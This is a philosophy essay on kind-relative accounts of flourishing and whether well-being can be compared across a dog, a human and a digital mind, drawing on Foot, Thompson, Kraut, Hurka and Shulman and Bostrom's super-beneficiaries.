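# Kind-relative flourishing and the comparison of well-being across different kinds of mind

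## Well-being, flourishing and the question of comparison

On Aristotelian accounts of the good life, a being does well, or flourishes, when it lives well as the kind of thing it is. A dog that runs, plays, eats and keeps company with other dogs is flourishing as a dog, and is no worse off for having no books. Such accounts are called kind-relative because the standard for a good life depends on the kind of being that lives it. They fit the way people talk about animals and plants, but it is much harder to see how they could be used to compare the well-being of two beings of different kinds.

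A sheepdog is healthy, works with sheep every day and sleeps by the stove at night. A woman has lost her job, sleeps badly and has drifted away from most of her friends, though she still reads, argues about politics and brings up a son she loves. A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, was built to prove theorems and does it superbly. Which of the three is best off? One can feel drawn to say that the dog is doing better than the woman, but about as strongly drawn to deny that her life is the worse one. It is not obvious how to begin comparing the digital mind with either of them. From here on, we assume that it has some well-being.

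Well-being, or welfare, is what is ultimately good *for* someone, as opposed to what is useful to them as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a good feature but doesn't benefit the painting. Well-being can be assessed at a moment or over a whole life, and it can be negative, since a life of unrelieved agony is worse for the one who lives it than no life at all. The same entry prefers "well-being" to "happiness", partly because things can be good for plants, but it would be odd to call a plant happy. "Flourishing" would cover plants too, but it may bias the discussion towards the idea that living things have natural purposes. Aristotle's word, *eudaimonia*, suggested the favour of the gods, and Greek speakers seem to have used it only for human beings, so it would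 have excluded two of the three lives above.

### Four accounts of what makes a life go well

*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham valued an experience by how long it lasted and how intense it was. A hedonist therefore looks for the same thing in the dog, the woman and the digital mind, even if it is hard to find, and the kind of being matters only insofar as it affects what the being feels. In a thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul waiting in heaven may choose either a very fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of a barely sentient oyster, with faint pleasures, for as long as it likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life is the better choice if it is long enough. Many people say they would pick the human life however long the oyster's lasted, and John Stuart Mill gave them a reason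 by holding that some pleasures are more valuable than others in quality. Some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. Both groups still rank the two lives, and neither treats the difference of species as an obstacle.

According to *desire theories*, well-being consists in getting what one wants. Part of their appeal comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Someone in the machine who wants to write a great novel only seems to be writing one. A desire theorist can say what is missing, since the person's desire is unfulfilled, but a hedonist has trouble doing so. If the digital mind wants only proofs and gets them, it may be doing extremely well on this view.

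According to *objective-list theories*, things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a person, and their value does not reduce to pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. If the same list applies to every kind of mind, the woman has some goods that the dog could never have, and the digital mind may have an enormous amount of one good and hardly any of the others.

*Perfectionism* adds that the things on such a list are good because they develop and exercise the capacities central to one's nature. In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Gilabert gives the traditional view in a form that covers any living thing: its good depends on its nature, its nature involves certain capacities, and living in accordance with those capacities is good for it. If acquiring knowledge belongs to human nature, then knowledge is good for humans, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is good for sheepdogs.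 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) counts Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green among the perfectionists, so the term covers a broad range of views, and a perfectionist need not share Aristotle's biology.

Most philosophers of well-being are invariabilists, who expect one theory to hold for every being whose life can go well or badly. Variabilists think that different theories may hold for different kinds of being, such as humans and other animals. Kind-relative accounts are somewhat hard to classify as either. An invariabilist can apply the single formula "living well as the kind of thing one is" to every being, but the formula sets a different standard for each kind. Accepting it does not settle how a good score on one standard relates to a good score on another.

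### Levels, differences and ratios

"Better off" can cover several claims, some of which assume more than others. Economists and philosophers developed the distinctions for comparisons between people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out formally. Comparisons of *levels* concern who is better off, comparisons of *differences* concern who gains or loses more from a change, and comparisons of *ratios*, as the term is used here, concern how many times as well off one being is as another.

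Suppose someone has assigned numbers to the well-being of the woman and the digital mind, and each then receives the same sum of money. Her well-being rises from 40 to 50. The digital mind spends the money on computing power, and its well-being rises from 60 to 90. On these numbers, the digital mind starts at a higher level than the woman, gains three times as much, and starts out 1.5 times as well off.

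Some of these three claims may depend on how the two lives are scored rather than on the lives themselves, just as the number given for a distance depends on whether it is measured in inches or centimetres. The table shows whether each claim still holds under four changes of scoring.

| Change in the scoring | Woman | Digital mind | Better off at the start | Digital mind's gain divided by hers | Digital mind's starting level divided by hers |
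|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 → 50 | 60 → 90 | Digital mind | 3 | 1.5 |
| Square all scores | 1,600 → 2,500 | 3,600 → 8,100 | Digital mind | 5 | 2.25 |
| Add 50 to her scores only | 90 → 100 | 60 → 90 | Woman | 3 | 0.67 |
| Subtract 30 from all scores | 10 → 20 | 30 → 60 | Digital mind | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply her scores only by 4 | 160 → 200 | 60 → 90 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Squaring both sets of scores preserves their shared order, so the ranking of levels stays the same. In general, if W is a being's score, replacing W with φ(W) leaves level comparisons unchanged as long as φ is increasing and is the same function for everyone. Level comparisons therefore require only a shared ordering.

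Comparing differences in well-being requires a shared unit. These comparisons stay the same when each being's score changes from W to aW + b, with the same positive a for everyone, even if b varies between beings. Adding 50 to the woman's scores therefore leaves the ratio of gains at 3 but reverses the ranking of levels. So it is possible, at least in theory, to know that the digital mind gains three times as much from the money without knowing which of the two is better off.

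Ratios of well-being levels have the strictest requirements. They need a shared unit and a fixed zero, so the only permitted change to the scale is multiplying everyone's score by the same positive number. If two lives score 60 and 40, the first is 1.5 times as well off as the second. Moving the zero up by 30 points makes the scores 30 and 10, and the first is now three times as well off, though neither life has changed. There may be a natural zero, the point below which a life is worse for its owner than no life, but any claim about ratios depends on it.

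The last row converts only the woman's scores to a new unit, which changes every comparison between her and the digital mind. Comparisons within her own life stay the same. Her gain is still a quarter of her starting level, and a gain of 20 of the original points would still have been twice as large. This happens when each being has its own scale and nothing links the two scales. The argument for incomparability is, roughly, that kind-relative standards permanently leave beings of different kinds without such a link. Researchers who estimate welfare ranges, the distance between the best and the worst momentary well-being that a being can have, are trying to supply that link.

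The question of whether there is any fact about who is better off is easily confused with a practical problem about measurement. Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, points out that welfare science has methods for measuring how an individual animal is doing but no established method for comparing the measurements of different individuals, least of all across species. Better instruments might solve the practical problem, but they would not help if there were no fact to detect.

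### Super-beneficiaries

Much of the recent interest in comparing humans with digital minds comes from the argument that digital minds might have stronger claims than humans to energy, money and public aid if they gained much more well-being from them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) define a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The term is a politer alternative to Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would seemingly have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose interests count for more because they have a higher moral status, regardless of how much they gain or lose.

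Efficiency depends on how much well-being a given quantity of resources adds, not on the level of well-being reached, so a super-beneficiary need not be better off than any human. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as many years of life, and if a year in a digital mind's life were only as good as a year in a human's, the digital minds would already be far more efficient. But judging the two years equally good requires comparing levels of well-being across kinds, so lower energy use alone does not avoid the problem.

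Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds could get superhuman welfare out of resources:

- fast and cheap reproduction
- a low cost of living
- subjective speed, with perhaps thousands of years of experience in one calendar year
- hedonic skew, meaning more of life spent in pleasant states
- hedonic range, meaning pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce
- preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist
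- preferences of superhuman strength
- objective-list goods and flourishing
- mind scale, since the most efficient size for a mind may not be the human one

The routes do not all support the same conclusion. A commentary written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the definition is about individuals while the first route is about numbers. The objection is fair, because a billion copies of a mind may have more well-being between them than eight humans without any one copy being especially good at turning resources into well-being. The commentary also expresses doubt that the greatest possible intensity of pleasure varies from one conscious mind to another. Shulman and Bostrom themselves see a difficulty in comparing the strength of preferences. A utility function derived in the standard way from someone's choices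 can be multiplied by a positive constant, or have a constant added to it, without altering any choice, so it takes some extra structure to bring two beings' preferences onto a common scale. This is the same problem as in the last row of the table, applied to desires.

Other writers define the term by capacity. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise to forecast the welfare of digital minds. One question was about super-beneficiaries, defined as beings with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was that such beings would account for 7.5 per cent of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Most of the reported reasons for doubt were about technology and incentives, but some respondents questioned whether "1,000 times" means anything when the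 minds are so different. They had a point, because the claim needs a unit common to both minds if capacity is the distance between a being's worst and best states, and a common zero as well if capacity is the highest level a being can reach.

Shulman and Bostrom are most confident that digital minds could far surpass us when they discuss the goods on objective lists. For example, they think a digital mind could start life with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong. It might also maintain more, deeper and much longer friendships than a human can, and pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing interest.

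Shulman and Bostrom then turn to flourishing, which they write might mean exercising one's characteristic capacities or achieving one's telos, the Greek word for an end or purpose. On an Aristotelian conception, a being flourishes to the degree that it realises its telos or essential nature. A digital mind could certainly exercise characteristic capacities. It might also have a telos in whatever sense humans have one, and they suggest this could come from a creator's intentions or from the evolutionary or other process that brought the mind into being and shaped its nature. They conclude that a digital mind could at least equal humans in flourishing and "probably go somewhat beyond" them, but they admit it is "less clear" how to understand *radically* superhuman flourishing on this kind of account.

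Shulman and Bostrom do not pursue this further, and they don't need to, since they claim only that super-beneficiaries follow from most of the currently popular accounts of well-being. But the gap is wider than their hedge suggests. "Equal" and "somewhat beyond" already place the digital mind and the human on one scale, and Shulman and Bostrom do not say what that scale is. If well-being is measured against a common list of goods, greater powers of friendship or reasoning raise a being's score. If the standard comes from the being's own nature, greater powers may also raise what counts as living well for it, and then it is uncertain whether it is better off than anyone else.

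Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human being. One can accept this and still rank how well the two are doing. A diet that keeps a cow healthy would make a cat ill, but a vet may still be able to tell which animal is in better health. The kind-relative accounts go further, because on them the nature of the being determines the measure of success as well as the means to it. If the sheepdog, the woman and the digital mind are each judged by a different measure, is there any fact about which of them is better off, or by how much?

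## Natural goodness: judging a living thing by its life form

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) and her former graduate student Michael Thompson developed the best-known modern account of where a separate measure for each kind of being would come from. Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is mainly a book about morality. She began with how people judge a tree or wolf to be good or defective, then argued that judgments of human character have the same structure. According to *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, whether something is good in this sense depends on how the individual relates to the life form of its species, which is the characteristic way of living of that kind of organism.

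### From a description to a verdict

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, imagines a jellyfish expert who finds an odd specimen on a distant reef. It has too many mouths, short tentacles and a very thin bell. The expert takes it for a badly deformed cross jelly, a familiar species, and suspects pollution. But the expert then finds that this reef and another many miles away are full of such animals. The expert decides that they are a new species, the umbrella jelly, and that the first specimen was sound apart from a few broken tentacles. The animal hasn't changed, but the expert now judges it by the standard of a different kind.

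Thompson distinguishes five forms of judgment in the expert's work. Here they are for an elephant.

| Judgment | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a kind | X is an S | This is an Asian elephant |
| Natural-historical judgment | The S has F | The Asian elephant has four legs |
| Description of the individual | This S lacks F | This elephant has three legs |
| Natural standard | An S that lacks F is defective in that respect | An Asian elephant with fewer than four legs is defective in that respect |
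| Verdict | This S is defective, as an S, in lacking F | This elephant is defective, as an Asian elephant, in having only three legs |

The account of natural goodness depends mainly on the natural-historical judgment, which is an unusual sort of generalisation. "The Asian elephant has four legs" doesn't mean that all, or even most, Asian elephants have four legs, so an elephant that has lost a leg doesn't refute it. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview by Voorhoeve (2009), Foot gives the example "Humans have 32 teeth", which is true in the relevant sense although very few people have all 32. Similarly, the eggs of the umbrella jelly develop into polyps and then into adults, though only a tiny fraction reach adulthood. Thompson remarks that if many more did, the seas would soon clog up with jellyfish. Adding "other things being equal" does not help much. *Natural Goodness and Natural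 Evil* (Millum, 2006) reports Thompson's view that nobody can spell out what the phrase covers without relying on further natural-historical judgments.

On Thompson's view, such sentences describe the life form itself, and they explain one another. The elephant has four legs in order to walk, and it walks in order to reach food and water. A complete, connected set of these judgments would be the natural history of the kind.

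Thompson argues that two descriptions can yield an evaluation because they already depend on the life form. When a bacterium divides, it reproduces, but when a human cell divides in much the same way, the body is only growing or maintaining itself. Nobody could tell which is happening from the cell alone. Similarly, recognising a stunted limb as a leg already requires some idea of how animals of that kind live, and judging it defective requires nothing more. This seems a good explanation of how a defect can be a matter of fact, but it doesn't yet explain why a defect should matter to the animal that has it.

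### Which traits count

As it stands, the inference implies defects where there are none. The heart pumps blood and also makes a lub-dub sound, but a heart that pumped silently would be no worse. Foot noticed this gap in Thompson's account and illustrated it with two birds. The male peacock needs his brightly coloured tail to attract a mate. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head that, as far as Foot knew, does nothing for the bird. A blue tit without one, she told Voorhoeve, would be "an oddity, a rarity, but not a defect".

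Foot therefore counted only traits with a function in the life cycle, which for plants and animals means development, self-maintenance and reproduction. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, reconstructs her derivation with the example of deer. Running swiftly is one of the ways deer maintain themselves and reproduce, so a deer ought to be swift, and a slow one is defective. The norm depends on what speed does in the life of deer generally, so it still holds when the swiftest deer happens to run into a trap.

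Surroundings make some difference to these norms. Foot thought speed had become less important for foxes now that many find food in cities. But she did not want the standard to depend on just any situation. Lacking fierceness might be useful to a predator in a zoo and still be a defect.

Defects of this sort do not always make an animal worse off. Foot held that there is something wrong with a honeybee that does not dance to show the others where the nectar is, even if the bee suffers nothing. An animal can also be worse off without having a defect. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, describes a breed of sheep that grows so much wool that it overheats unless somebody shears it. Short wool in summer would do the sheep good, but it is not part of how the sheep's traits work together, so an unshorn sheep is at a disadvantage without being defective. What is good for a creature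 may therefore differ from what makes it a good member of its kind.

### The human will

Foot changed her mind more than once about whether everyone has reason to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts that in the 1970s she compared morality with etiquette and argued that people who care nothing for morality may be villains without being irrational. In *Natural Goodness* she treated the will as a part of a living being that, like other parts, can work well or badly. A gull that cannot pick out its own chick's cry has defective hearing. Foot argued that people who see no reason to keep their promises likewise have defective practical reason, because humans depend on one another and need a way to bind themselves to do things for each other. In *Interview with Philippa Foot* (Lewis, 2003), she accepted Thompson's summary of the book's main idea, that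 vice is a form of natural defect.

Foot also borrowed the philosopher Peter Geach's remark that humans need virtues as bees need stings. The comparison is slightly uncomfortable because a honeybee dies when it stings, but Foot did not think that human good consists in survival and reproduction. Moosavi explains that, on Foot's account, a good human life has more varied elements than a good animal life, and people characteristically achieve them by reasoning about what to do. Someone who chooses to have no children is not living badly for that reason alone. Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a similar theory, also includes enjoyment and freedom from pain among the goods of sentient animals, so even the sheepdog's good may extend beyond survival and reproduction.

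### Three layers of the theory

Thompson's *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* distinguishes three layers of claims that critics of Foot often conflate. One layer, *logical Footianism*, includes the pattern of judgment in the table, in which he finds "nothing specifically practical or moral". It also includes the claims that practical reason could be a characteristic power of a life form, as sight is, and that what counts as reasoning well could differ between life forms. For example, members of one possible species might reason only about how to get what they want, while members of another might treat having made a promise as a reason in itself.

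*Local Footianism* is the claim that human beings act on some considerations of this non-instrumental sort. *Substantive Footianism* identifies these considerations as roughly those of the traditional virtues, including justice, benevolence and prudence. Callicles, who dismisses justice as mere convention in Plato's *Gorgias*, could accept the logical and local claims but reject the substantive one, because he has a different conception of human life.

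A claim about well-being needs only part of Foot's account. For the sheepdog, the basic pattern of judgment is enough, together with facts about dogs and some link between being a sound dog and being well off. The woman who has lost her job and drifted away from her friends is a harder case, because we must also decide whether reading, political argument and bringing up a son belong to a good human life, and how much the lost friendships matter. Those decisions involve substantive claims about human beings, but the claims need not be Foot's. Callicles could apply the same pattern to her life and judge it very differently. The basic pattern already makes the standard depend on the kind, so someone who rejects everything Foot wrote about virtue may still face the problem of comparing the woman with the dog.

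### The objection from evolutionary biology

If the functions of traits have to do with survival and reproduction, it seems natural to use evolutionary biology to identify them. Millum argues that we should, and that Foot's theory of morality then fails. He adopts the philosopher Ruth Millikan's definition, on which a trait has a function, roughly, if it exists because earlier copies of it performed that function. Sparrows have mottled brown plumage because it hid their ancestors from predators, so the plumage has the function of camouflage.

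Natural selection usually involves trade-offs. Deer could be faster if they had longer legs and less fat, but they would store less energy and might take longer to mature, so a well-functioning deer is only moderately fast. Millum thinks virtue works the same way. People who never keep their promises lose the benefits of cooperation because nobody trusts them, while people who always keep them miss the gains from cheating strangers they will never meet again. The best-adapted human would therefore be honest with friends and business partners but break promises when nobody could find out. If moral criticism were criticism of natural defects, we could reproach people for being kind to strangers. Millum takes this to refute Foot. The same argument would count at least as strongly against a theory of well-being based on natural goodness, which would imply that the careful cheat is flourishing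 and an honest neighbour is falling short.

Moosavi lists seven critics, including Millum, who appeal to evolution in this way. The standard reply is that natural-historical judgments are not hypotheses about evolution. Foot says that calling a trait an adaptation places it in the history of a species, whereas giving its function means saying what part it plays in the lives of individuals at a certain time. *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* says that the "life form" in her work and Thompson's is the everyday concept, not the specialised one of evolutionary theory. The history of science gives this reply some support, since William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart circulates the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published a theory of natural selection.

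Millum replies that everyday beliefs about function often come from science and will change with it. He adds that functions can be hard to identify. A stag's antlers might be for defence against predators, fighting other males, or both. Biologists can sometimes test such claims by finding out what a trait was selected for, but Foot and Thompson have no comparable test. This objection is fair, and appealing to everyday concepts does not answer it.

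Thompson has an answer in the human case. People know that they are hungry without observing themselves, and can work out by reflection that hunger belongs to the life of their kind. He suggests that they might know in a similar way how a human being reasons well about what to do. If so, no discovery about the advantages of cheating among our ancestors would settle what good human reasoning is. But this answer does not help with antlers, or with any life form other than one's own.

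Moosavi acknowledges another limit of the theory. Volcanoes form, become active, erupt and become extinct, and each stage depends causally on earlier ones, but a volcano that never erupts is not defective. A trait has a function in Foot's sense only if it contributes to something *good* in the organism's life. We cannot identify that good by neutral observation alone, because we must first make some assumptions about what is good for the creature. This protects the theory from Millum's argument, but it also makes the theory poorly suited to discovering what would be good for an unfamiliar kind of creature.

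Levy's objection is harder to answer, because it needs no evolutionary theory. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the previous male's cubs, which makes the females ready to breed sooner. This is part of how lions live, so by Foot's standards a lion that does it is a good lion. Organised criminals also live off what others produce, keep their rivals out and sometimes kill the children of the people they replace. If "Humans prey upon each other" is as true a statement of natural history as the one about lions, then a successful gangster is a good human being by the same standards.

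Defenders can answer that the human way of life involves practical reason, so we cannot decide whether preying on others belongs to it just by noticing that some people do it. That seems right, but then the description of human life already relies on ethical judgment, so it gives less independent support to the ethical conclusion. This is a smaller problem for a theory of well-being, which requires some truth about what it is to live well as a human but doesn't have to derive it from anything more basic.

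Moosavi is sympathetic to Foot's project but argues that the standard for judging a living thing should come from the make-up of the individual, not the species. Her example is a goat born without forelegs, which the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It developed large hind limbs and a curved spine, learned to hop, and lived for a year before it died in an unrelated accident. By the natural history of goats it was defective, yet it seems to have managed perfectly well. If Moosavi is right, the problem of comparing well-being could arise even between members of the same species.

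### One life form at a time

Thompson notes that a movement that would be lame in a hare is sound in a tortoise. An animal is always sound or defective *as* a hare or *as* a tortoise, and without reference to its kind there is no standard to apply. A goat might gain from running like a lion, but Moosavi observes that goats do not count as defective or "naturally worse-off" for being slower than lions. Thompson applies the same idea to practical reason. He argues that humans can no more tell what would give a Martian a reason to act than what would make a Martian's eyesight good, and he thinks Foot should admit that injustice might not be a defect in a Martian.

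Suppose the sheepdog is sound in every respect and the woman falls short in one or two. The dog is then sound as a dog, and the woman's life is defective in those respects as a human life. To conclude that she is worse off than the dog, we would need a further premise connecting the two standards, such as that complete soundness is worth the same in every kind, or that some life forms make better lives possible than others do. Neither premise follows from any number of natural-historical judgments, because each judgment is about a single kind. Even within one kind, the pattern yields a separate judgment of each trait but no rule for combining them, so we cannot use it to decide whether a lame dog is worse off than a deaf one.

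There may still be other standards that apply across kinds. Thompson allows that we can evaluate a living thing in more than one way, since a dog may be badly deformed as a dog and still win a prize at a show of St Bernards. But the prize is not obviously good for the dog, and anyone who proposes a common standard for the dog and the woman would have to explain why it measures well-being.

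## Kraut's developmentalism and other accounts based on capacities

Foot started from what makes a wolf or a human being a good one of its kind, whereas the philosopher Richard Kraut starts from what is good *for* a living thing, so his theory is about well-being from the outset. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he defends what he calls developmentalism, the view that, in favourable conditions, a living thing flourishes by growing, maturing and making full use of the powers it naturally has early in life. On this view, whatever stunts those powers, or stops the mature creature from using them, is bad for it.

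On Kraut's analysis, "good for" expresses the same relation whether it is applied to plants, animals or people. Something is good for a living thing if it suits that thing and serves it well. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the examples of a ficus, a poodle and a daughter. What suits each of them differs because they have different powers. A ficus does well if its roots are sound and it keeps its leaves. A flourishing human being develops cognitive, affective, sensory, social and physical powers, and enjoys using them.

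The details of flourishing can also vary within a kind. Kraut told Marshall, in the interview *Against Absolute Goodness*, that two children with different temperaments and talents might need to develop in radically different ways, and that the many species of human well-being belong to a single genus. Artefacts are different because, as Kraut notes, a car has no flourishing of its own.

Much of the support for developmentalism comes from ordinary beliefs about children. Toddlers want to swallow marbles, so a desire theory gives bad results for them. A version based on plans and considered goals doesn't apply to toddlers, because they have none. Yet plenty of things are obviously good or bad for a two-year-old, and parents usually think of them in terms of growing up well. LeBar, in *Development and Reasons*, considers this attention to childhood one of developmentalism's strengths, along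 with its extension to other species.

Kraut also adopts a working hypothesis that affects how we might compare beings of different kinds: something can be good for a person only if the person enjoys it. Butler (2023), in *The Place of Pleasure in Neo-Aristotelian Ethics*, calls a commitment of this sort "diluted hedonism" and argues that Aristotelians should reject it. The condition can't hold for every living thing, since a ficus enjoys nothing, so the general formula is a little less uniform than it first appears.

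Kraut also holds that a person's cognitive, affective, social and physical powers contribute roughly equally to well-being. LeBar objects that the ancient philosophers gave practical reason a special role, because it directs how a person develops the others, whereas Kraut treats it as one power among many. If the powers also had equal weight across species, the woman's greater powers of reasoning would not automatically count for more than the sheepdog's greater speed.

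### Whether the theory is more than a list

Kraut wants to say which things are good for us and explain why they are. Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, argues that Kraut does the first but not the second. "Developing properly" may mean little more than improving, and a creature's powers may be just whatever it can do or be. If the terms are this loose, Kraut's formula is compatible with almost any theory of well-being, even the desire theory, since humans have a capacity to form preferences and try to satisfy them.

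Sobel thinks the theory can't explain anything without a principled way of getting from the nature of a species to a list of the powers that matter. One way, roughly that of Foot and Hursthouse, is to derive the list from facts about the species and from what benefits living things in general, and only then check it against common beliefs about well-being. Kraut often seems to do the reverse, adjusting the list until it agrees with those beliefs. For example, humans have destructive powers, and some people enjoy using them. Kraut denies that this is good for them, but his reason is that we see no merit in the idea when we think about it. He doesn't derive the answer from anything about flourishing in plants or animals. Sobel makes the same complaint about the equal weighting of the powers.

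Sobel would accept a method that adjusts the theory and the common beliefs to each other, provided that the theory helped justify the conclusions. But when Kraut does argue from the general theory, Sobel finds the arguments unconvincing. Kraut likens receiving feigned love to imagining exercise, which does nothing for the muscles. Sobel answers that a person deceived by a good enough actor might learn a lot about living with someone, and do better in the next, genuine relationship. If so, the false relationship did develop the person's powers, and developmentalism can't explain what was missing from it.

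In *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, Kraut (2013) defends a bottom-up method. He argues that if we list the things that are good for people, and allow for how varied good human lives are, we will find that they are united by their relation to the flourishing of our natural capacities. That could be a real discovery about the list. But in *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein (2024) points out a difficulty for anyone who argues for this type of theory from its attractive results. If we revise our account of human nature whenever it gives an unwelcome result, we guarantee a plausible list, so the list's plausibility is no evidence for the theory.

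I think Sobel is largely right about explanation, although the list may still be correct. The gap in explanation matters more for other kinds of mind. Without a rule for deriving the powers that count from a being's nature, we have to rely on our existing beliefs about what makes its life go well. People have many firm beliefs of this sort about humans, fewer about dogs, and hardly any about digital minds, where we most need help.

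### Pain

Pain is hard to explain for any theory based on the exercise of capacities. Kraut suggests that when we feel pain, our sensory system is disordered from the point of view of our well-being. In a review of the book, Fletcher (2009) replies that if someone pokes him with a stick and it hurts, his sensory system is working perfectly. Fletcher also thinks Kraut has the explanation backwards. Kraut seems to count the system as disordered because the sensation is bad, but a developmentalist ought to show that the sensation is bad because some power is disordered or stunted.

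Pleasure raises a similar problem for these accounts. In *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, Kauppinen (2023) compares someone who can't contemplate the heavens because of a piercing headache with someone who can't do so because of a blissful massage. Neither is using their reason, and if feeling things is itself a capacity, both are exercising it, yet the one with the headache is clearly doing much worse.

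Gwen Bradford proposes that pain is bad because nearly everyone has the standing aim of feeling good rather than bad, so pain is a failure of practical reason. Kauppinen objects that removing the practical reason of people in agony would be no mercy if the agony remained. On his own account, the aim of ending an unpleasant experience comes from the experience itself, not from the sufferer's species, and the sufferer fails by that standard for as long as the experience continues. If he is right, a sheepdog and a woman who are both in agony fall short in the same way, and at least one part of their well-being looks comparable.

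### Hurka's perfectionism

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) starts from metaphysics, whereas Kraut starts from common sense. Hurka holds that the good consists in developing, to a high degree, the properties essential to human nature, roughly those that nothing could lack and still be human. In von Kriegstein's reconstruction, the theory needs the principle that developing central human capacities is good, a test for which capacities are central, and an account of how each is exercised well.

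For example, Hurka argues that knowledge is good because theoretical rationality is essential to human beings, and exercising it well consists in having many true and justified beliefs that are connected in complex ways. Von Kriegstein objects that this doesn't follow, because someone can exercise a capacity well and still fail. A careful thinker with misleading evidence can reach a false belief while reasoning no worse than someone who had better luck and gained knowledge. Hurka later became a pluralist and now counts pleasure as a separate good that perfectionism doesn't explain.

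Hurka would not call this a theory of well-being, because he rejects that concept, along with "good for", and asks only which states of affairs are good. Von Kriegstein treats him as a theorist of well-being anyway, because he thinks Hurka is trying to answer the same questions. For comparisons between kinds, the most important feature of Hurka's theory is that perfection comes in degrees. For example, one person can have more true beliefs than another, with more connections between them. This raises the question of what the degrees measure.

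### Amounts and shares

A perfectionist can measure how far a being develops and exercises its powers by the amount of capacity it exercises (*absolute perfectionism*) or by the share of its own potential it realises (*proportional perfectionism*). Kraut's phrase about making full use of one's powers suggests a share, while Hurka's talk of a high degree suggests an amount, but neither phrase is conclusive.

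Suppose, unrealistically, that we could measure each of Kraut's five powers in units that apply to both dogs and humans. In the table, the first number in each pair is how much of the power the individual exercises, and the second is the most that individual could exercise. The sheepdog exercises its powers nearly to their limits, but the woman does not.

| Power | Sheepdog | Woman |
|---|---|---|
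| Cognitive | 9 of 10 | 70 of 100 |
| Affective | 27 of 30 | 40 of 80 |
| Sensory | 54 of 60 | 28 of 40 |
| Social | 27 of 30 | 27 of 90 |
| Physical | 45 of 50 | 20 of 40 |
| Absolute score (sum of the amounts) | 162 | 185 |
| Proportional score (average of the shares) | 0.90 | 0.54 |

If a being exercises an amount *a* of each power and could exercise at most *p*, its absolute score is the sum of the *a*s and its proportional score is the average of the ratios *a/p*. The woman is better off than the dog on the absolute version and much worse off on the proportional one, though the facts about their lives are the same in both calculations. The difference between the two scores may be why we can feel drawn to say both that the dog is doing better and that the woman has the better life.

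On the absolute version, the ranking depends on the units we choose for each power. If we measured sensory power in units half the size, both sensory amounts in the table would double, and the totals would become 216 for the dog and 213 for the woman, reversing the ranking. To avoid this, an absolute perfectionist has to say how much smelling is worth a given amount of reasoning. Giving the powers equal weight doesn't settle this until we know what counts as equal amounts of them.

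The proportional version avoids that problem, since 108 of 120 is the same share as 54 of 60. But it works only if there is a fact about the most that each being could achieve. It also assumes that equal shares amount to equal well-being, which is close to saying that full flourishing is equally good in every kind.

Proportional perfectionism also implies that having more unused potential makes a person's life go worse. If the woman had twice the cognitive potential listed in the table and nothing else about her life changed, her absolute score would stay at 185, but her proportional score would fall from 0.54 to 0.47. It is hard to believe that her life would be going worse for her merely because she could have done more.

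The choice between the proportional and absolute versions makes a large difference for digital minds. If the theorem-proving mind's only power is proving theorems, and it uses that power fully, its proportional score is 1. Making it a thousand times more capable could not raise that score. On the absolute version, its score would rise with every improvement and might eventually far exceed those of the dog and the woman.

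A similar choice comes up within a single human life. Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, argues that if we judge children by the standards we use for adults, children are worse off than adults. If we judge them by different standards, we can't compare the two, and children are neither better nor worse off. Tomlin finds both conclusions uncomfortable when he considers two imaginary people. Erin takes pills that keep her a child, physically and mentally, at 55. Dane takes pills that make him a fully grown man at six. Both seem to have been harmed, but if childhood and adulthood are incomparable, it is hard to say what either has lost. Proportional scores would let us compare children with adults despite the different standards, but a child thriving as a child would then be as well off as a thriving adult.

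In his Tanner Lectures, *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) says that one reason to grow up is that better things are in store for us as adults, because the best things in life are most fully available once our powers have matured. A purely proportional theory can't account for this advantage, because greater powers raise the maximum we could achieve along with what we do achieve. So although Kraut's formula mentions the full use of our powers, he seems to think that the extent of those powers matters too.

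### McTaggart's oyster

By the time of those lectures Kraut had changed his theory. He expanded them into *The Quality of Life: Aristotle Revised* (2018), which Theunissen describes in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being* (2023) as a break with the earlier view. Kraut now holds that well-being consists entirely of good experiences, a position he calls experientialism. He thinks pleasure is only one of the things that make an experience good, so the position is not hedonism. When a person is absorbed in a painting, their thoughts, emotions and perceptions all help make the experience worth having. Developing and using one's powers still matters, but only because of the experiences it brings.

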